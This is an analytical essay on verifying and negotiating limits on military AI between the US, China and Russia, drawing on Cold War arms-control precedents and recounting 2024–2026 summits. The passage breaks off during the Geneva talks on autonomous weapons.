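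A government would be most tempted to break limits on military AI if it feared losing its nuclear forces, and its ability to order their use, in a surprise attack. Protecting those forces, for example by moving them or hiding them better, would probably do more than any inspection to keep it within the limits.

### Caps on large training runs

Most technical work on verifying AI agreements in 2025 and 2026 has concerned training runs, in which developers build a model by processing vast amounts of data on thousands of specialised chips. A cap would limit the number of calculations in any one run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for enforcing agreements on advanced AI, and divides the job into monitoring declared data centres, tracking new chips and finding undeclared data centres.

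Watching declared sites is mostly an engineering problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests jointly monitoring the entrances so that nobody can remove chips unnoticed, and letting inspectors install their own cameras. Scher and Thiergart think entrance monitoring, which has a precedent in the START nuclear treaty, could be ready in under two years. Some other checks become difficult when a site mixes old chips with new ones.

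*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty that would let inspectors slow the connections between chips. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one usually does, so slow connections would obstruct training while still allowing everyday use of existing models. If inspectors still could not be sure what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

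Under other proposals, inspectors would rerun part of a declared job or check a cryptographic record of it. Like the sensor at the missile factory, the cryptographic check is meant to let inspectors confirm one fact without exposing the company's other secrets.

New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. The smuggling cases that Dodge and Hochberg cite show how chips might go missing on the way. China would also have to open its own chip factories to monitoring or shut them.

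Undeclared sites are the weak point in verification. Using public sources, the research group Epoch AI located data centres holding about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million would remain unaccounted for after further tracing.

How easily an AI data centre can be found depends on its size, which researchers measure in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. A site equivalent to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that are unusual for such a small building. A program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like a hospital's, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. A government that tried hard to hide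 a site might conceal 10,000 chips or, with much more difficulty, 100,000.

How much this matters depends on the cap. The proposals set theirs between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ calculations. If an H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, a secret site would reach the cap in roughly these times:

| Hidden chips (H100 equivalents) | Cap of 10²⁴ | Cap of 10²⁵ | Cap of 10²⁷ |
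|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

Generous caps are much easier to verify than strict ones. To exceed a cap of 10²⁷, a cheater would need a very large secret site or a great deal of time, and either would give spies and whistle-blowers a chance to discover the violation. A cheater could exceed a cap of 10²⁴ within a month in a building that looks like a hospital from above.

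A generous cap on training compute might give safety researchers several years, but it would not work indefinitely. If training became three times as efficient each year, the rate Leopold Aschenbrenner described, a training run that takes 10²⁷ calculations today would take about 10²⁵ in four years. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

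Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge several limitations in their analysis. It does not cover how China and the United States would check each other's enforcement, or the legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes that inspections would cause. It also excludes consumer chips. The 10-megawatt limit on detection rests on a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. The analysis does not consider what the other side would do after detection.

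That last gap again raises Dodge and Hochberg's point about punishment, but punishment would be simpler than in the 1930s. Britain and France would have had to threaten Germany with force, whereas an American government that caught China breaking a cap could let its own laboratories resume work. The cheater would keep its head start, so this works best if cheating is detected within weeks rather than years.

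Even a perfectly verified cap on the computing power used to train AI would not limit drone swarms, because the software that guides a drone to a tank takes far less computing power to train than the largest language models do.

### Rules on behaviour

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments limit how states use technologies in the dead zone instead of which ones they own. For example, two navies could agree that their uncrewed boats and aircraft will stay at least 500 metres from the other's crewed ships. Sailors could check this with the radar and cameras they already have. Neither navy would need to read the other's code or visit its factories, and the rule would apply whether a person or a program was steering.

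A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, so a party could break the rule almost at once. The crew would notice just as quickly, but perhaps too late to protect the ship. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that a state can respond to a violation only after the harm is done. A distance rule, like the crisis procedures Kevin Rudd proposed, could not stop a planned attack.

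Short of an attack, a government would mostly evade the rule by making excuses. It could blame a lost radio link, use unmarked drones or claim that the video was fake. One incident might prove little, but a pattern would be hard to explain away, and the other navy could respond by flying its own drones closer. Because each breach is small and easy to answer in kind, the rule resembles the kind of repeated game in which restraint is easiest to sustain.

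### What would hold each limit in place

| Limit | Time needed to break it | Who would notice | Main reason to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on autonomous weapons, defined by software | Hours or days | Perhaps nobody before combat | Weak, especially in wartime |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Minutes, with a system built in advance | Probably nobody | Fear of losing control |
| Generous cap on training runs | Months or years | Satellites, spies and, if admitted, inspectors | Likely detection, once inspections exist |
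| Distance from crewed ships | Seconds | The ship's crew | Retaliation in kind |

Only the distance rule can be checked properly now. A generous cap on training might be verifiable within a few years if both governments admitted inspectors, but the same technical tools could only partly verify a strict cap. Human control of nuclear launch rests only on self-interest, which is fairly strong. A ban on autonomous weapons that depends on their software cannot be checked well, and in a long war self-interest would not support it either. Premise 4 is persuasive about that ban but too sweeping as a claim about every agreement on military AI.

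## Did ideological enemies manage an arms race before?

The Cold War is the closest thing to a test of whether states with opposed values can limit their weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union each thought the other's system of government should disappear, and each built an arsenal that could destroy the other. They failed at one ambitious arms agreement, mostly kept two modest ones, and signed another that Moscow soon secretly broke.

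### What NSC 68 recommended

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and weeks later the communists took power in China. President Truman ordered a review of American strategy, and in April 1950 a group led by Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, sent him its report, *NSC 68* (1950).

Nitze's group wrote that the Soviet Union, unlike earlier would-be conquerors, was "animated by a new fanatic faith" and wanted absolute authority over the rest of the world. They described a conflict between freedom and slavery, in which Moscow could not tolerate freedom anywhere because its example threatened Soviet rule. They conceded that the West lost little materially when communists took over Czechoslovakia in 1948, since Moscow already had the use of the country's resources. But because they saw the conflict this way, they still counted the takeover as a worse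 loss "in the intangible scale of values". By this reasoning, almost any place is important enough to fight over.

Only some of the doubts Nitze's group had about negotiation came from ideology. Soviet diplomats could keep secrets, ignore public opinion and make offers without consulting allies. An agreement on atomic weapons alone would disarm the United States more than the Soviet Union, whose armies would still dominate Europe. Inspectors would need free access to the whole country, which the group thought incompatible with Soviet rule at the time. The group also wanted Washington to assume bad faith until Soviet policy changed decisively, and doubted that the policy could change that much unless the Soviet system did.

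NSC 68 argued that, for some time, any offer of a general settlement could be "only a tactic" for winning public support and reducing the immediate risk of war. Even if Moscow unexpectedly accepted effective limits on both atomic and conventional arms, it argued, Washington should hesitate unless other Soviet policies changed too. Moscow could therefore do very little to prove this view wrong.

But Nitze's group rejected a preventive attack, and their immediate aim included "coexistence on tolerable terms". They were also willing to sign agreements that Washington could enforce, or whose violation it could detect in time to respond.

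*NSC-68* recommended a rapid military build-up without estimating its cost. The defence secretary was committed to a budget of no more than $13.5 billion, and Truman sent the document back for estimates (Drew, 1994). North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and by December Truman had endorsed a $48.2 billion defence budget for fiscal 1951, more than three times the old ceiling. The invasion probably did more than the document to raise spending, though *NSC-68* had given Truman a plan to adopt when the war began.

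The prose was meant to persuade. Dean Acheson, then secretary of state, recalled that its purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'". Nitze later disputed that it was as much advocacy as strategy, but Drew points out that Nitze had said at the time that the drafters wanted "a gospel which lends itself to preaching". The language of freedom and slavery is therefore uncertain evidence of what officials privately believed, as are the Chinese speeches discussed earlier.

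### The Baruch Plan

American officials had already tried to negotiate atomic disarmament. In March 1946 a committee under Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous atomic plant. The United States would gradually hand over its bombs. Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman had chosen to represent the United States, presented a tougher version in June. He wanted swift punishment for violators, no Security Council veto on atomic matters, and a survey of Soviet uranium as a first step.

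Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. States would punish their own violators, and the veto would stay. The Americans would have had to disarm before knowing whether anyone else was secretly building a bomb. On 31 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan had no chance of adoption because Moscow could veto it in the Security Council.

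Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its secrecy about its research and about its uranium, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that an inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival.

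Neither government wanted the deal badly enough to solve that problem. In August 1945 Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko saying forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Stalin approved a proposal for international inspection bodies in November 1946, but they would have operated within the Security Council system, and his foreign minister had suggested them after the Americans attacked the Soviet position for omitting controls.

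Many American officials thought the United States could stay ahead for years. A joke in wartime Washington was that the Russians couldn't deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they didn't know how to make a suitcase. By mid-1946 the Truman administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb three years later, and by 1959 the world had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

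*Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, draws a lesson for AI from the plan's failure, which it attributes to states' reluctance to give up sovereignty. That is part of the explanation, but Zaidi and Dafoe think several other causes would have been enough to make it fail. One was that only one side had the bomb, so no sequence of steps kept both safe. Relations between the two governments were also getting worse, but they had been allies against Hitler only a year earlier and were still on friendlier terms than they would be for most of the next four decades.

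### The missile agreements of 1972

A second crisis over Czechoslovakia almost indefinitely postponed the next serious attempt to limit arms. The superpowers were about to begin talks on strategic arms in August 1968 when Soviet troops invaded the country to crush its reform movement. The talks still opened in November 1969, and Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972.

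The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. It limited defences because a state with a good shield could strike first and hope to survive the reply. Even if every interceptor worked perfectly, 200 could have stopped at most 200 warheads. The Soviet Union had 1,618 silos for intercontinental missiles, so an attacker could not have escaped retaliation.

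The other agreement, usually called SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, capped missile launchers for five years while the two governments negotiated a fuller treaty. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives these ceilings:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Silos for intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Missile tubes on submarines | 710 | 950 |
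| Modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

Nixon accepted a lower number in every row, which a government that cared only about relative gains would be unlikely to do. SALT I did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile, and the United States led in both, which helped make up for the lower numbers. The Senate still objected to the gap and asked for equal limits in any future treaty.

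As the State Department (1972) explained to Nixon, each side would check compliance with both agreements through its own "national technical means", chiefly satellites, rather than inspectors. Each promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or obstruct it through deliberate concealment. A joint commission would discuss suspicious cases. Because satellites could count silos, Soviet rulers did not have to open their country, a step that Nitze's group had thought both necessary and impossible.

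The negotiators also planned for technology that did not yet exist. They defined a missile defence by its function, as a system to counter ballistic missiles in flight, and said it "currently" consisted of interceptors, launchers and radars. If someone invented a defence based on other physical principles, the two governments would discuss limits on it. A treaty on military AI would need similar provisions, because any list of banned software would soon be out of date.

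Both governments broadly kept to the launcher ceilings, but the competition moved to warheads, which the ceilings did not limit. Both sides put several warheads on each missile, and their warhead totals rose steeply. The Americans had this technology first and did not want to give it up. Within a few years the Soviet Union had it too, on larger missiles that could carry more warheads. In 1974 Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated for Nixon, said he wished he had thought the consequences through.

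The Soviet Union also broke the ABM Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside the country, where the treaty did not allow one. American satellites spotted it in 1983. Moscow denied the violation for years, admitted it in 1989 and then dismantled the radar. The treaty ended when the democracy, the United States, legally withdrew in 2002.

The two governments do not seem to have improved their opinion of each other before signing. Three days afterward, Nixon and Brezhnev issued a joint declaration, the *Basic Principles of Relations* (reproduced by the American Presidency Project), which said that differences in ideology were "not obstacles" to normal relations and promised not to seek unilateral advantage. The encyclopedia article *Superpower Diplomacy*, from American Foreign Relations, notes that the Soviet side drafted most of the declaration and that it glossed over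 the conflicts at the heart of the rivalry. Brezhnev told his party in 1976 that détente, the easing of tension in those years, did not abolish the class struggle.

Nixon had mined the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, two weeks before he flew to Moscow. The two governments' friendly words came after the bargaining, and their conduct contradicted those words. But the Soviet leadership had mellowed since Stalin died in 1953, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened both governments. The conflict of values was therefore less intense than in 1946, though each government still expected its own system to outlast the other's.

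### Rules for ships that met at sea

During the same visit, the Soviet and American navies agreed on how to behave when they met. Their warships had been shadowing each other at close range for years, sometimes dangerously. In May 1967 the American destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet destroyers on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier.

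The US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, signed on 25 May 1972, required ships watching the other side to stay far enough away to avoid a collision. It forbade ships to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and it forbade pilots to stage mock attacks or perform aerobatics over ships. The two navies agreed to use common signals, warn each other of dangerous exercises, and meet every year to review complaints.

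The Soviet negotiators wanted a fixed minimum distance, but the Americans preferred a general duty of care, and the final text contains no figure. A fixed distance would have been easier to check, like the 500-metre rule for uncrewed vessels described in the previous section, but a captain might have treated it as permission to come that close.

Dangerous encounters became less common but did not stop. During the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, the American and Soviet fleets crowded each other in the Mediterranean and repeatedly broke the rules. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The annual meetings continued through the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the tension of the early 1980s, when most other contacts between the two militaries had stopped.

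The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is the clearest case of enemies agreeing without changing their opinion of each other. Naval officers on both sides wanted to keep their ships and crews, and they could discuss a near miss without discussing communism. The agreement did not reduce the size of either fleet.

### The treaty the Soviet Union broke

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect in 1975, is the best evidence for those who distrust arms control. Its members promised never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins for hostile purposes, and to destroy any they had within nine months. The treaty did not provide for inspections. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

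Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969, after advisers told him that biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, so he gave up almost nothing by signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet government signed it too and then greatly expanded its own programme. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, an organisation of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that worked on weapons. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who developed anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war.

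In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American intelligence suspected the truth but could not prove it, and the full scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

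The United States and the Soviet Union were hostile to each other when they agreed to ban biological weapons, and that hostility helped to undermine the ban. Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat before emigrating to the United States, later wrote that his colleagues had not believed the Americans had given up their weapons. The treaty had no inspections that could have reassured them or caught them cheating. Talks on adding inspections failed in 2001 when the United States rejected a draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American drug companies and defence laboratories.

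Within seven weeks in the spring of 1972, the Soviet government made promises about biological weapons that it would break on an enormous scale, and promises about missiles and naval conduct that it would largely keep. Its ideology was the same in both cases. The Americans could see missile silos by satellite and watch Soviet destroyers from their own ships, but a fermenter that makes anthrax looks like one that makes vaccine. This supports the view, common in the theory of inspection, that detection matters more than trust.

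But the limits of satellite monitoring support Nitze's group. Moscow first accepted regular inspections inside its weapons sites in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, after Mikhail Gorbachev had begun to open up Soviet society. For agreements that needed foreign inspectors on site, political change did come first. Most proposed checks on AI training would also need foreign inspectors on site.

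### Victory or coexistence

Americans disagree about which part of this history to apply to China. Kurt Campbell and Jake Sullivan's 2019 essay *Competition Without Catastrophe* warned against copying the Cold War. Containment was based on the expectation that the Soviet system would eventually collapse, and they saw no basis for expecting this of China, which is richer than the Soviet Union was and more closely tied to the world economy. They wanted Washington to seek favourable terms of coexistence and manage the competition rather than try to end it. They still favoured military deterrence in Asia, with more missiles and uncrewed vehicles and less reliance on aircraft carriers. In 2023, as Joe Biden's national security adviser, Sullivan repeated that he did not expect an ending like the Soviet collapse.

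Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, and Mike Gallagher, a Republican who had led the House committee on competition with China, replied in *No Substitute for Victory* (2024) that Biden's officials were repeating the mistake of the 1970s, when Moscow had used détente to add to its arsenal and back revolutions abroad. They thought Ronald Reagan did better by rearming and setting out to win. They called for defence spending of 4 or even 5 per cent of national income, much tighter limits on China's access to Western technology, and a willingness to accept more friction. They argued that China's rulers would eventually give up trying to prevail over the United States, and that the Chinese people would look for a government that did not depend on repression. Gallagher joined Palantir later that year.

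Détente disappointed those who had hoped it would restrain Soviet behaviour generally. Soviet and Cuban forces intervened in Angola and Ethiopia, and in 1979 the Soviet army invaded Afghanistan. But Reagan's record combined competition with management. His administration kept up the naval meetings, stayed roughly within the inherited launcher limits until 1986, and signed the 1987 treaty with a communist government that few expected to fall four years later. His defence spending may have hurried the Soviet collapse, but most historians give more weight to the failing Soviet economy and Gorbachev's decisions.

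Rush Doshi, whose book made the fullest case that China's aims are expansive, replied to Pottinger and Gallagher that seeking this kind of victory would risk uncontrolled escalation and lose Washington the support of its allies. So someone can believe China's aims are expansive and still want to manage the rivalry. Chinese leaders who believed that Washington wanted to end their rule would also have less to lose from a crisis, and less reason to accept any limit that left them weaker.

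Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, calls for a new détente built on arms control for AI. He quotes Anthropic's advice in May that American policymakers "lock in a 12-24 month lead", and fears that such talk could push Xi Jinping to seize control of Taiwan's chip industry before the gap grows. He writes that the Soviets would not discuss limits until they had caught up, but that China needs to discuss them now because it is behind and vulnerable to an American attack.

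The Baruch Plan is a bad precedent for that hope. Stalin was behind and vulnerable in 1946, and he responded by building a bomb as fast as he could. A weaker power may want talks, but it has reason to resist any limit that would keep it behind. If Ferguson is right about China's fear, Washington would probably have to offer something that reduced that fear, and he argues that the United States should restrain itself first.

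### Where the comparison breaks down

Zaidi and Dafoe think that relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were much more zero-sum than those between today's great powers, and that today's powers know far more about each other. Both differences should make agreement easier now, but most of the others they list make it harder. Hiroshima showed everyone what an atomic bomb could do, whereas the accidents people fear from AI are hard to picture. Additional nuclear weapons also added little once a state had enough to retaliate after any attack, and nobody has found a similar point for AI.

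Missile makers each had one customer for their missiles, while the companies that build the most advanced AI have hundreds of millions, so a cap on their research would cost them sales as well as contracts. Zaidi and Dafoe expect private firms to advance the science whatever governments do, which seems too strong given the Commerce Department's order restricting two of Anthropic's models. But a president who signed a limit would have to impose it on firms that are racing one another as well as China. Ferguson therefore wants two agreements, one between the governments and one in which the companies would stop selling ever more powerful models to the public. Rules of conduct avoid this problem, because a navy can keep its drones away from a foreign ship without any company's permission.

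Software is also harder to count than silos. Missile negotiators had a milder version of this problem, since satellites could see a silo but not how many warheads its missile carried, and the competition moved to warheads. Limits on data centres would probably have a similar effect, by giving laboratories more reason to look for efficient algorithms. In 1972, a treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union could cover nearly all the missiles that mattered, but more states can take part in an AI arms race. *US-China Multilateralism in the Age of Military AI* (Araya and He, 2024) cites the Cold War treaties as precedents but describes a far more fragmented world, in which many countries will build or buy AI weapons.

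Trade is the other major difference. American trade with the Soviet Union peaked at only about $4.5 billion, in 1979. In 2024 the United States and China exchanged about $580 billion of goods, roughly 30 times as much after inflation. Each government can therefore punish a broken promise in ways Nixon could not. Washington can withhold chips, and Beijing can withhold metals that chipmakers need, such as gallium and germanium. But trade also puts commercial parts into weapons and makes economic dependence a military worry. Pottinger and Gallagher want to cut China off from much Western technology now. If Washington did so, it could no longer threaten a cutoff as the penalty for cheating.

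## What have the United States, China and Russia agreed on military AI?

American and Chinese leaders have agreed that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and that their governments should warn each other about serious AI incidents. Russia has joined neither agreement. All three countries belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members agreed in November 2026 to spend two years working on an instrument for autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be binding. None of these commitments limits the military AI that any of the three countries may build.

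| Date | What they agreed | Who | Form | What would reveal a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | US, China | Similar official summaries of a meeting | Probably nothing |
| September 2026 | A channel for reporting AI incidents | US, China | Both governments' lists of summit results | Silence after an incident |
| September 2026 | To conclude a memorandum on military crisis communication | US, China | A promise with no date | Long delay |
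| November 2026 | Humans take part in major military actions | US, China | An American official's spoken account | Very little, since there is no agreed text |
| November 2026 | To hold talks on nuclear risks | All three | A joint declaration that omits AI | Long delay |
| November 2026 | To work for two years on an instrument for autonomous weapons | All members of the convention | A consensus decision | A missed deadline |

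### From The Hague to Lima

The Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a short, non-binding call for armed forces to use AI responsibly. The Dutch had not invited Russia, which had invaded Ukraine a year earlier. The United States published its own declaration, with more detailed principles on testing and human responsibility. More than 50 states have since endorsed it, but China and Russia have not.

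A communication channel is of little use if one side won't use it. That same month, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers. Beijing declined, although the two ministries had had a direct telephone link since 2008.

Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met near San Francisco in November 2023 and agreed to begin talks on AI. They also agreed to reopen military contacts that Beijing had cut off in 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan.

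The US-China AI talks opened in Geneva in May 2024. Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) gives the list of participants that China published. The list includes Chinese officials for science, industry, planning and the internet, and American officials from the National Security Council and the departments of State and Commerce, but nobody from either defence ministry. Chinese officials also objected at the meeting to American restrictions on their country's AI industry.

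In September 2024 South Korea hosted the second REAIM summit, again without Russia. The summit's "blueprint for action" was more specific than the text from The Hague, with passages on risk assessment and human control. About 60 states endorsed it, including the United States. China had endorsed the Hague text but did not endorse the blueprint.

At their last meeting as presidents, in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The White House announcement and the official Chinese summary both included this point. The two leaders also called for prudence in developing military AI. The US National Security Commission on AI had recommended such a pledge in 2021, but it wanted Russia to join as well.

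The pledge, made nine weeks before Biden left office, covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles, a president who ordered retaliation because of that report would still be keeping the pledge. Inspectors could hardly check compliance, but the pledge also required little change, because neither government was known to be planning to let software launch its missiles.

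### Three meetings between Trump and Xi

The third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, attracted less support than the first two. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its 20 principles, and this time the United States declined, as China did. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma. The two refusals probably have different causes, since China had already dropped out when the text became more specific, while the United States dropped out after a change of president.

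Direct talks between Washington and Beijing made more progress. When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted a "protocol" mainly to keep the most powerful models away from non-state groups. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested discussing chip export disputes in separate meetings.

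Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and kept chip controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called these talks the first US-China dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), although Chinese officials had also described the 2024 meeting in Geneva as the first.

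The ministry counts the new dialogue as part of the regular trade talks. UDN, a Taiwanese news site, reports that two economic officials, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, chaired it. Having economic officials in charge may help the dialogue survive disputes between the two militaries, but a Treasury secretary has little say over how a navy uses its drones.

Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published a list of results. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), places AI seventh. The two sides agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and on a channel for AI incidents. The list also includes a plan for the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

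The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes the dialogue and the channel in nearly the same words. The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. An "SI incident" in American documents can therefore involve ordinary software. Neither government's passage on AI defines an incident or names the officials who would answer a call.

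The planned memorandum may matter more for military AI than the incident channel. If an American drone lost its link and flew at a Chinese ship, officers at sea would have to deal with it long before treasury officials heard about it. But as of September, the armed forces had agreed only to write the memorandum.

On the rivalry itself, Trump said the United States would not slow down, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Business Today reports that Xi asked for competition within limits, warned against a zero-sum contest and wanted better communication between the armed forces. These positions are easier to reconcile than they sound, because a channel for reporting accidents doesn't require either country to slow down.

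In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he had also suggested discussing AI agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. These dangers come mostly from third parties or from the technology itself, so the two governments can discuss them without revealing or giving up any of their own weapons.

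### Two accounts of Shenzhen

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi spoke about AI in general, urging both countries to guard against its safety risks and make sure that it always remains under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* adds that the Chinese account promised an action plan for a stable relationship, and that Washington had not yet published its own account.

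The military part comes from Bessent, who described it on CNBC the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes three versions of the understanding. Bessent first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation should start without a human involved.

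The first of these versions would forbid drones from choosing their own targets. The last would let a general order an attack and leave thousands of drones to pick targets within it, so the Pentagon could go ahead with its planned swarms. Chinese commanders could presumably do the same. Nobody has said what counts as "major".

None of the written statements issued after the talks contained the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails". The Chinese account supports the general principle of human control. Bessent's interview is decent evidence that the leaders discussed military AI, but much weaker evidence that Xi accepted a rule about it.

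Kitsch Liao, who studies China at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their enemies. Unless written rules define which decisions must stay with people, he argued, commanders on any side could come to rely on AI's advice under the pressure of war. He also thought analysts had produced too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war.

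UDN reported on 21 November that the two governments had confirmed the next session of the AI dialogue for 27 November. It is unclear whether the session took place or whether the incident channel is working.

### A declaration without AI

Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November for the first meeting of the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that all three governments published their joint declaration, in versions that differ mainly in the order of the names. Its four points cover nuclear risks, reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts, but not AI.

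The leaders affirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, a statement Ronald Reagan made in 1984 and issued jointly with Mikhail Gorbachev the following year. They also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no date. Putin told reporters that the document set no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

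This kind of language has a poor record. The American, Chinese and Russian governments had issued the same sentence with Britain and France in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. Putin soon put his nuclear forces on higher alert.

New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, provided for inspections but expired in February 2026. China refuses three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller, though the Pentagon expects it to reach about 1,000 warheads by 2030. If the promised dialogue takes place, officials could use it to discuss AI in missile-warning systems, which the 2024 American and Chinese pledge does not cover.

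### Five days in Geneva

While the leaders were in Shenzhen, diplomats in Geneva were arguing about autonomous weapons. They were reviewing the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, recounts how the text changed over the week. He openly favours a treaty, but his account of the drafts is detailed:

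- On Monday, 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda. A clear majority nonetheless came to support negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states were willing to finish in a year.
- By Thursday evening, delegates had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol".
- On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mostly spell out existing law. Few people seemed to know what that was.
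- At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft proposed to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3.30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

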